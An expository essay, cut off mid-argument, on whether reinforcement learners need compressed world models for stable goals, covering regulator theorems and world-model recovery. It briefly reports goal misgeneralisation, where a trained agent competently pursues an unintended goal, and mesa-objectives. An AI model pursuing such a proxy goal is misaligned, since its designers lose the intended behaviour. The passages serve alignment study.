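# Do reinforcement learners need compressed world models to keep their goals stable?

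## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent might be a game-playing program, a robot or a language model. Its designers specify the reward and leave most of the rest to training. They rarely specify what the agent should know about its surroundings, or what it should aim for once those surroundings change. According to one line of thought, a capable agent ends up with a world model, meaning information that could be used to predict the effects of its actions, and this model determines which goals the agent can keep pursuing.

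Put as a single sentence, the claim is that reinforcement learners need compressed world models to keep their goals stable. It contains three steps:

1. An agent cannot perform competently without a world model.
2. Training favours a compressed world model over a detailed one.
3. That world model keeps the agent's goal the same when conditions change.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Competence might require a world model, but training might leave that model full of useless detail. An agent with a compact, accurate model might still drift from one goal to another, because predicting what will happen does not determine what to aim for. A proof that every competent agent has a world model would not show that reward alone produces one, since training can fail to produce a competent agent.

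The essay *Convergence Towards World-Models* argues informally for part of the claim. It considers systems shaped by feedback, such as a neural network in training or a species under natural selection. Such a system starts out ignorant of which features of its environment drive the feedback, so it does best to pick up every regularity it can. The more causal links lie between its actions and the source of reward, the more of the environment the right action depends on. This supports a link between competence and world models, but it fits less well with the idea that those models must be compressed. The essay expects the model to grow towards completeness, and allows a coarser one where a high-level summary of the environment is good enough. It explains the persistence of goals separately, by the order in which the agent learns its rules. Rules that control a good proxy for the reward gain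 priority early, and a better-aimed rule that arrives later cannot displace them because little reward is left for it to add, so the agent keeps the wrong goal.

### A small grid world

In a simple example, an agent and a target, such as a piece of cheese, occupy different cells in a room of five cells by five. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The experimenter can put the cheese somewhere new at the start of each episode.

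A state is a full description of the situation. Here it consists of the two positions, so there are 25 × 24 = 600 states in which the episode is still running. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. On a dry floor, all these probabilities are 0 or 1. If the floor is slippery and one move in ten fails, "right" moves the agent one cell to the right with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It could be a table with 600 rows, but it is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

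The agent's score for an episode is its return, a sum in which later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the cheese is four moves away on a dry floor. The shortest path gives a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. An agent that wanders and takes six moves gets 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, define regret as the best achievable expected return minus the agent's own, so the wandering agent's regret is about 0.14.

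*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative version of regret for agents that take a goal as part of their input. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. On either measure, competence means low regret over a stated set of tasks. The choice of tasks matters as much as the amount of regret, because an agent can have zero regret at reaching the top-right corner and be useless at everything else.

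So far the agent observes the whole state. Suppose it observes only the four cells next to it, which makes the room partially observable. From any of the nine interior cells, it now sees four empty cells unless the cheese is next to it. Murphy calls this kind of ambiguity, where different places look the same, perceptual aliasing. The right move can differ between those places, so the agent needs memory. Its memory state is whatever it retains of its history. At each step, an update rule computes a new memory state from the old one, the latest action and the new observation.

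An agent could keep its entire history, but the history soon becomes unwieldy. If the agent keeps less, memory aliasing occurs: some different histories produce the same memory state, and the agent must treat them alike from then on. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) therefore treats memory as a partition, which sorts histories into groups. Some aliasing is harmless, such as forgetting which of two routes led to the current cell, but the agent loses a good deal if it forgets which side of the room it saw the cheese on.

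### Learning with and without a model

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns the transition and reward functions from experience and uses them to work out a policy, either by calculation or by looking ahead through the consequences of possible actions. It often alternates between these two stages. A model-based agent in the room would learn that "right" moves it one column over, and could simulate routes before taking a step.

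Model-free training uses no model and does not require the agent to predict the next state. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow from taking action a in state s. For the room, that means 2,400 estimates. After a move that yields reward r and leads to state s′, Q-learning shifts Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, so that actions with high returns become more likely.

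"Model-free" therefore describes a training procedure and leaves open what the trained network contains. A large enough network could learn to predict the effects of its actions if doing so helped it earn reward, even though the training objective has no term for prediction.

### What counts as having a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition suits an introduction to the field but is too broad for testing the claim, since almost any trained network would qualify. Three narrower senses are more useful.

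An agent may have an explicit simulator, a component that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction. In model-based systems, the designers include this component and know where it is. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts such models with implicit ones, in which knowledge of the world is in learned representations and no part of the system generates imagined futures.

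A world model may instead be recoverable from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition function with bounded error, and ask whether the policy alone is enough to determine one. For example, suppose one step on the direct route to the cheese is slippery and fails with probability p, while a dry detour adds two moves. Getting past the slippery spot takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. If an agent that minimises its expected number of moves takes the direct route, an observer can infer that p is below two thirds, even if nothing inside the agent represents p. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) also study the policy, asking how much information about the environment an optimal one contains. They make no claim about the form an internal model takes.

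The remaining sense concerns the inside of the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires that a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world off the network's intermediate activity. Further conditions exclude trivial cases. Finding the coordinates of the cheese inside the network shows nothing about what it learned if the agent's input already lists them or the task requires them as output. For the model to be causal, the representation must also affect what the network does. For example, changing the represented position of the cheese from the agent's left to its right should make the agent turn right.

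A table of 600 correct moves, copied into the agent from elsewhere, shows how much these senses differ. The table contains no simulator, and Li and colleagues would not say it has a model, just as they deny that a lookup table has one when it predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly. But the table's choices still carry information about the room. The reverse also happens, when a network's activity contains a perfectly readable map that its later layers do not use.

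Representing a state is also different from predicting what an action will do to it. Li and colleagues set out criteria for representing states and leave the effects of actions to future work, whereas Richens and colleagues require the transition function. Here, an internal record of where the cheese is counts as part of a world model, which is complete only when it also includes information about what the moves do.

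### What counts as compression

Compression can mean fewer bits. Once the agent's position is known, specifying which of 24 cells holds the cheese takes about 4.6 bits, while choosing among four moves takes at most 2. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) counts bits in roughly this way, by limiting how much information a policy may use on average in each episode. Harwood and colleagues instead measure the mutual information between environment and policy, which is how much learning the optimal policy reduces one's uncertainty about the transition function. An outside observer could learn a great deal about the environment from an agent's policy even if the agent took less information from its observations.

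Compression can also mean merging states. In an open, dry room, the best move depends only on where the cheese lies relative to the agent, so merging states with the same relative position reduces 600 states to 80. The merged description no longer always shows whether a step away from the cheese will hit a wall, but a good policy never takes that step. The states can be merged further into four groups, one for each recommended move. The agent still takes a shortest path, but it can't work out the path's length from the groups. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the aim of such methods as shrinking the state space while keeping what matters for decisions. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies groupings of states whose values, rewards or transitions are similar but not necessarily identical.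 A looser standard of similarity allows more compression.

The third meaning is a simpler setting of the network's parameters. Elliott and colleagues measure this with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which they derive from the geometry of the regret surface around a given setting. Roughly, a low LLC means that a large region of nearby settings performs almost equally well, so the policy does not depend on exact parameter values. Because the LLC describes the whole policy, a drop in it would not by itself show that the network contained a world model or that such a model had become simpler.

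These measures can give different results for the same agent. The four-group rule makes very few distinctions, but an agent that stores it as a table still fills in 600 rows.

### Reward, goal and target

The reward function is the experimenter's scoring rule. It shapes the policy during training, and after that the agent's actions no longer depend on it. The agent's behavioural goal is what it competently pursues once trained, which observers judge from its choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, do this by putting two objects in a maze and recording how often the agent reaches each one first.

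The test works only in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. If the cheese sits in the top-right corner in every training episode, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" lead to the same moves and earn the same reward, so an agent with either goal can reach zero regret. If the cheese is then moved to the bottom-left corner, the corner-seeker still takes a shortest path across the room, avoids every obstacle, and stops in the empty top-right corner. It is fully competent but has a goal that nobody intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure goal misgeneralisation and produced it in trained agents using a very similar maze. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out that even when the scoring rule is correct, the agent can learn a different goal that agrees with it during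 training.

An internal representation of a target is different from both the reward and the behavioural goal. The corner-seeker might track the cheese's position precisely, perhaps because cheese blocks its way, but never head for it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define a mesa-objective more strictly still, as the criterion a learned system uses when it searches internally among possible outputs or plans. They contrast such a system with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose, without doing any search itself.

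### What counts as a stable goal

A goal can persist in new environments, where the agent's parameters stay fixed while the room changes: the cheese moves, the walls move, or the room grows. If the goal doesn't persist, the agent pursues something else well, which is different from losing capability and bumping into walls. The difference matters for the claim because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, a better transition model can make matters worse if an agent plans with a biased internal estimate of reward, since the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

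Stability through further training is a different property because the agent's parameters change. For example, one might train an agent to reach cheese, then train it to reach a bell, and then offer it both. Brown and Young study training sequences of this kind. An agent's success at finding cheese in unfamiliar rooms is weak evidence of whether its preference for cheese would survive training on the bell.

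The agent's model of the world can also change while the room stays the same. Suppose its goal is to reach the cell that contains the cheese, and a sharper camera leads it to represent the floor as a continuous surface with crumbs scattered across it. Its new model may have nothing that corresponds to "the cell that contains the cheese". This is an ontology shift. The essay *The Pointers Problem* raises the same difficulty for human values, because the things people value may not exist in a lower-level description of the world.

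None of these kinds of stability requires that the goal be the intended one. The corner-seeker's goal may be very stable indeed.

Holding a target also does not obviously require prediction. Suppose an agent follows a fixed rule: if the cheese is in a column to the right, move right; if it is in a column to the left, move left; otherwise, move up or down towards it. The agent finds the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it, and follows it if it moves halfway through an episode, without ever forecasting the result of a move. *On Goal-Models* similarly describes a rocket that keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects, without evaluating how bad it would be to miss in one direction or another.

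If a wall stands between the agent and the cheese, an agent following the rule will push against the wall indefinitely. An agent that could predict the outcome of its moves might plan a way round, and a memorised detour would also work as long as the wall didn't move. Whether the rule refutes the claim depends on what the claim means by "world model". The agent has no simulator and no internal representation of what its moves do. But the rule pairs "cheese to the right" with the move "right", and an observer who knows that the rule succeeds can infer from this pairing what the move does.

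## Whether a good controller must model what it controls

The cheese-following rule works without predicting anything. Conant and Ashby's theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, is much narrower than the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which seems to say that no such controller could be a good one. They presented the theorem as proof that the brain must model its environment. *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* (2021) notes that people usually take it as a strong argument for model-based methods in AI. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, recast it as a tool for designing AI with world models.

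### A theorem about removing randomness

Conant and Ashby's proof uses three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's response. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, and it is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

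Suppose a photographer's darkroom has one window with a blind. Outside it is sunny, overcast or night, each a third of the time. The room is correspondingly bright, dim or dark when the blind is open, and always dark when it is closed.

Suppose a regulator always closes the blind when it is sunny or night, but only half the time when it is overcast. The room is then dark with probability 5/6 and dim with probability 1/6, an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always closing the blind when it is overcast reduces the entropy to zero. More generally, if a regulator responds to one state in ways that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is likelier overall, or either response if the outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome.

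At night the blind makes no difference, so a regulator that tosses a coin at night is still optimal. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators, like this one, are not models, but call them needlessly complex. Without the coin-tossing, the response is a function of the state, R = h(S), which is all they mean by "model" in their conclusion.

The rule "always closed" is a function of this kind. It gives the same response to all three states and regulates the room perfectly, so it counts as a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at the blind. The rule "closed by day, open at night" also qualifies. The theorem's standard of simplicity excludes only randomness, so by that standard neither rule is simpler than the other. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, concludes that it makes little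 sense to call a constant response a model, and that the theorem is really about random variables and entropy.

The theorem does not require even a perfect regulator to carry information about the current state, let alone about the transition function, so it does not support the popular reading that a good controller must model what it controls. It also has little bearing on goals, because its standard for a good regulator is low entropy, which means only that the outcome is predictable. In an example Harwood repeats, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as a good regulator.

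### When memory has to hold a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out another weakness, which is that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to S, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Wentworth instead gives the regulator some evidence X about the state and has it maximise expected utility. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, and one without needless variation responds in the same way. It behaves as if it had calculated the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence, and used only that distribution to choose its response.

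Harwood proved a matching result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Both results concern only which inputs lead to which outputs. Neither implies that the regulator contains a model, and one that always gives the same response can still satisfy them.

Wentworth's main repair adds memory. The regulator receives X, stores a memory M, and only then receives Y, which determines the decision problem it faces. For example, suppose an agent glimpses a room before the lights go out, and depending on what it saw, the cheese is on the left with probability 0.6 or 0.8. If the agent only ever has to pick a side, it should go left in both cases, so its memory doesn't need to distinguish them. But if it may later have to choose between searching the left side for cheese worth 1 and taking a sure reward of 0.7, its memory must distinguish the two cases, because it should search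 if the probability was 0.8 and take the sure reward if it was 0.6. If the sure reward could be any amount between 0 and 1, the agent would need to remember the exact probability.

The general result has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It receives evidence before it learns which decision problem it faces.
- It stores as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The possible problems are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one problem has different best actions.

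Under these conditions, M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. If M merged two different posteriors, the regulator would do badly on some problem, and if M separated two pieces of evidence with the same posterior, it would waste memory.

This puts a compressed summary of the world inside the regulator, but the compression is an assumption. An agent with no need to save memory could store the whole glimpse and decide equally well. The result also requires a variety of problems, and an agent that pursues one goal in one environment may never face problems that require it to distinguish between its posteriors. M contains probabilities of states but nothing about how actions affect those states. Any such knowledge would have to be in the rule that turns M and Y into an action. Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, but they do recover transition probabilities.

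### A copy of the disturbance

The internal model principle of control theory is a stronger claim about what a controller contains. Roughly, if a controller perfectly cancels every disturbance in a class, and still does so when the controlled system changes somewhat, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. Sontag, in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, credits the principle's best-known form to Francis and Wonham, who proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s.

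A heater shows how this works. Let y be the room's deviation from its set temperature. At each step half of the deviation disappears on its own, the heater adds u, and a draught adds d:

y′ = 0.5y + u + d

If the heater responds only to the current deviation, with u = −0.5y, then y′ = d, so a steady draught of −2 degrees per step leaves the room 2 degrees too cold. A stronger response shrinks the error but cannot remove it, and beyond a certain strength it makes the temperature swing more and more widely.

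Now suppose the controller also keeps a running total z of past deviations and sets u = −0.5y − 0.25z. The total stops changing only when the deviation is zero. It settles at −8, where the heater supplies the 2 degrees that the draught removes. If the draught is −3, the total settles at −12, and the deviation is again zero.

Engineers call this running total an integrator. The draught is constant, so it follows the law d′ = d. When the room is at its set temperature, the integrator follows the same law, z′ = z, and its stored value keeps producing the signal that cancels the draught. A heater with a fixed extra output of 2 would cancel the first draught but not the second, so a constant action fails once the controller must cancel draughts of different sizes. A disturbance shaped like a sine wave would require an oscillator of the same frequency instead of an integrator.

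Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that needs no linear equations. Its assumptions are demanding:

- **Stability.** Whatever its starting point, the whole system ends up in a set of states whose changes follow those of the outside signal.
- **Perfect regulation.** The error there is exactly zero.
- **Error feedback.** The outside world drives the controller only when there is an error. With no error, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.
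- **Detectability.** The controller's behaviour over time distinguishes the states of the outside signal.

Wonham proves from these that the controller's dynamics include a faithful copy of the signal's dynamics. A further result derives the error feedback as well, if regulation stays perfect under a rich enough set of changes to the system's parameters. Sontag explains that in Francis and Wonham's theory, those changes affect only the controlled system, not the controller. For linear systems, *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives necessary and sufficient conditions. The controller needs a copy only of the signal's unstable dynamics, which here means the part that does not die away on its own.

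The principle applies only to agents that achieve exactly zero error, and few trained agents do. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the example of an on/off thermostat, which typically lets the temperature cycle around the set point. The thermostat has no integrator and doesn't need one, because it never holds the temperature exactly.

The copy also leaves out what the controller's actions do. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) analyses a formulation in which the modelled environment receives no input from the controller or from the system it controls. The integrator reproduces the draught's steadiness but does not predict how much a burst of heating will warm the room. Baltieri and colleagues show that an observer can interpret such a controller as tracking a hidden state by Bayesian inference, but only in a simple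 form in which observations never alter the estimate, much as a correctly set clock tracks the time of day without checking it.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have built many agents that do their tasks without any apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these agents by changing what it means to have a model. Under its theorem, an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings arrive.

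The setting is deterministic, with discrete time steps. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action. In response, the environment changes state and produces a sensor reading, which updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty "regulating set", which is a set of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once in it.

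A thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Starting from "on, 19", the system passes through "on, 20", "off, 21" and "off, 20", and then repeats. These four combinations of heating state and temperature form a regulating set.

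The observer ascribes to each thermostat state the belief that the temperature is one that occurs with it. "On" means "19 or 20", and "off" means "20 or 21". When the thermostat is on, a reasoner with its belief would expect heating to produce 20 or 21. If the next reading is 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the true temperature. If the reading is 20, the thermostat stays on and its belief remains "19 or 20". That belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit beliefs to lose information as long as they never exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

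They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when its ascribed beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof matches each condition on the regulating set to a condition on the beliefs. The set is closed if and only if the beliefs update consistently, it lies within the good set if and only if every belief implies success, and it is non-empty if and only if at least one agent state has a belief that some environment state could satisfy.

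The theorem therefore applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret the doorstop as having a detailed model of its surroundings, but the belief attributed to it never changes. The observer can always use the true environment as the model, though they may find a simpler one more useful. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects.

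A model that an observer can always ascribe does not explain why regulation succeeds. Because the theorem is an equivalence, saying that the thermostat has consistent beliefs that imply success only restates that it regulates the room. The observer also supplies the model's content, since nothing in the thermostat records that heating adds one degree. If heating added three degrees, the same thermostat would overshoot, and the observer could no longer ascribe the same beliefs to it. The ascription therefore gives no independent reason to expect the agent to keep reaching its target when conditions change.

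How beliefs vary between states is more informative. The doorstop has one unchanging belief and the thermostat has two, while a detective might have thousands, each depending on earlier evidence. Once the observer has chosen an interpretation, this variation depends on how the agent and its environment interact. Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer a way to measure it. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

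### Shared algorithmic information

Ruffini defines a model by shared information instead of beliefs or copied dynamics. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For a world W and a regulator R, both of them programs, the shared information is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

M is the number of bits saved by describing the regulator and the world together, and Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model if M is positive. The regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. The gap Δ is the complexity of the output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on.

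The theorem assumes that the world and regulator interact deterministically for a fixed number of steps, with no outside noise. It also assumes a universal prior, which halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length. Given the output x, a particular pair then has a posterior probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), up to a constant factor. Simulating the world without the regulator reproduces the "off" output, so the world must be at least about as complex as that output. Combining these facts gives

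P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. If the gap is large, any particular pair that shares little information is very improbable. The result needs no linear equations or perfect regulation. K is not computable, but Ruffini suggests estimating the gap with ordinary compression software.

Ruffini goes further and concludes that low shared information in general becomes exponentially unlikely as the gap grows. This does not follow, because many pairs that are each improbable can together be probable. Suppose the light outside the darkroom is randomly on or off in each of 1,000 hours. Describing the light in the room takes about 1,000 bits with the blind open but only a few with it always closed, so Δ is nearly 1,000. The rule "always closed" shares almost no information with the record of the light outside, and the theorem correctly gives each such pair a probability of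 roughly 2^−1000. But about 2^1000 different records would leave the room equally dark, so together these pairs have a substantial probability. A large gap can therefore occur with a constant action that carries almost no information about the world.

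## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A regulator that always responds the same way can satisfy the Good Regulator theorem, because some systems are easy to regulate without knowing anything about them. More recent theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the agent does well across enough different environments or goals. An observer who knows the agent's goals can then calculate the environment's probabilities from its choices.

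### One goal in many environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the agent's goal fixed and change its environment. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention sets or shifts a variable from outside, as when someone turns a barometer's needle by hand. This does not change the weather, although the needle normally predicts it. A table of correlations would not show that the needle predicts the weather without affecting it.

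The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no practice in the changed environment. Suppose its expected utility stays within δ of the best achievable after every local intervention (one that changes a variable without reference to the others) and every random mixture of these interventions. Then, in almost all environments, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the agent's utility. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

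Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. Suppose a drug is worth 1 to a patient who has a certain disease and −1 to one who does not, and 80% of patients have the disease, so the drug is worth 0.6 on average. The doctor then hears that someone has cured a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients. The drug's average worth is now 0.6(1 − q) − q, so a good doctor stops prescribing it once q passes 0.375. An observer who finds this switching point can calculate that 80% of patients originally had the disease. The observer can then repeat the search after an intervention that makes every patient smoke. If the switching point moves, smoking affects the disease. The proof uses such switching points to reconstruct the whole graph.

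This theorem comes closest of the group to the claim that goals need world models to stay stable. The agent pursues the same utility function while its environment changes, and it can't do that well under every local intervention unless its policy encodes the relevant causes. But Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for any utility function over the same variables. The same model would work just as well for the opposite goal, so it cannot be what keeps the agent's goal stable.

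The theorem is also limited to decisions that do not change the variables on which utility depends. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, does not change the disease. This restriction matters for reinforcement learning. In the grid room, each move changes the agent's position and therefore its later rewards, so the theorem does not apply. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases because they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

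The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data show that a symptom and a disease occur together but not which causes the other, no training method can guarantee good decisions after an intervention on either. Richens and Everitt accept that a simple reward signal may not be enough to learn a causal model, even though an agent that has to adapt would benefit from having such a model.

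### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and at each step it chooses an action deterministically based on its history and current goal.

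The simplest goals are to reach a set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal offers a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a series of actions that must all work. If it is unlikely to succeed, the robot should look for the engineer, so its choice depends on how likely each option is to work.

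To count as competent, the agent must keep its relative regret to at most δ on every composite goal of depth up to n, so good results on some goals cannot make up for bad results on others.

Adapting to new goals requires less knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose a state records both whether it is raining and whether the ground is wet. An agent that plans within this environment needs to know how often the two occur together after each action, but not which causes the other. It needs to know that only if the environment might change, for example if someone might wet the ground with a hose.

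### Finding the point where the bet flips

Suppose "right" moves the agent out of a slippery cell with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to recover that number from the agent's policy. The observer gives the agent a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Move up first. Then try "right" from the slippery cell 100 times, succeeding at most k times.
- Move down first. Then try "right" from the slippery cell 100 times, succeeding more than k times.

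The agent must return to the cell between tries, but it has no time limit and can reach the cell from anywhere. Its chance of success therefore depends only on which alternative it chooses, and its first move commits it to one of them. The number of successes in 100 tries follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
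| 60 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 69 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the observer raises k from 0, an optimal agent moves down until k reaches 70, then moves up. The procedure estimates the success rate as (70 − ½)/100 = 0.695.

An agent with a regret of 0.1 can make some worse choices, but none that move the flip in this example. At k = 69, it must win with probability at least 0.9 × 0.549 = 0.494, so it can't choose "at most 69", which wins with probability 0.451. At k = 70, it must win with probability at least 0.484, so it can't choose "more than 70", which wins with probability 0.462. Even with a regret of 0.5, the agent has to switch somewhere between 68 and 72.

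By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole transition function. The general error bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. Here n is the depth of the goal, which is not the number of tries. The first move counts as one sub-goal and each try as two, so 100 tries have a depth of 201. With a rate of 0.7 and a regret of 0.1, the bound is about 0.048. At a depth of 100, which leaves room for only 49 tries, it is about 0.07. The bound is loose, because the proof uses a general inequality that holds for every value of P, n and δ. The actual error in the example is 0.005.

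For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. So an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every very deep goal must still encode very accurate probabilities.

Rare events are an exception. If "right" succeeds less than 0.6% of the time, an agent with a regret of 0.1 bets on "at most k" for every k in 100 tries. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero, and the agent doesn't need to. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions. Such a model is compressed in the sense that it contains fewer distinctions, but the theorem only permits this compression and does not require it. The theorem requires a more detailed model as the agent becomes more capable, which fits poorly with the idea that competence requires a compressed one.

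### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it only has to reach targets on its next step. When such an agent picks "right" over "up", we learn at most that "right" is at least as likely to reach the target. The two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the policy is compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1.

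Deeper goals reveal more because they allow finer comparisons. An observer can tell which of two actions is better from a single step, but can measure how good one action is from a hundred tries.

### Simpler bets and an experiment

The bets in the proof are unwieldy because each goal has to list every acceptable order of successes and failures. When one goal is "at most 70 successes in 100 tries", the two alternatives together list 2¹⁰⁰ orders. In their experiments, Richens and colleagues used a simpler bet between a run of successes and a run of failures.

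Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that bets of this kind are enough to recover a world model. Suppose an optimal agent would rather bet on three successes in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on the failure than on four successes in a row. If p is the probability of success, then p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72. If the agent also prefers 33 successes in a row to ten failures in a row, but prefers the ten failures to 34 successes, then p is between 0.697 and 0.701. The error shrinks in proportion to log n/n. For suboptimal agents, the proof requires a regret below one half, though Cifuentes thinks this condition is probably unnecessary.

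Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, each of which had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and then posed bets at depths from 10 to 600. At a depth of 10, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. At a depth of 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Increasing the depth beyond 100 made almost no difference to the error.

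All of the agents violated the theorem's assumptions, so its guarantee did not apply to them. At every depth, each agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, meaning it had no chance of success where an optimal agent would have had some. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with low average regret, and the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

These agents were model-based, however. Each estimated transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its bets, although the recovery procedure had access only to the bets. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that the designers built in, but it does not test whether model-free training produces one. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each state-action pair about 100 times, and estimating a probability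 of 0.2 from 100 observations typically gives an error of about 0.03.

Richens and colleagues give a variant of the theorem that fits this reading. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. This variant assumes the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that agents need one.

### Average regret and random choices

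Few real agents do well on every goal, and many choose their actions partly at random. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi replaces worst-case regret with average regret and allows random policies.

The argument starts from a single bet. Suppose the two alternatives win with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent picks the worse one 15% of the time. It wins with probability 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675, which is 10% below the best possible 0.75, so its regret is 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it can pick the worse alternative every time and still have a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore limits mistakes only on bets that have a clear favourite.

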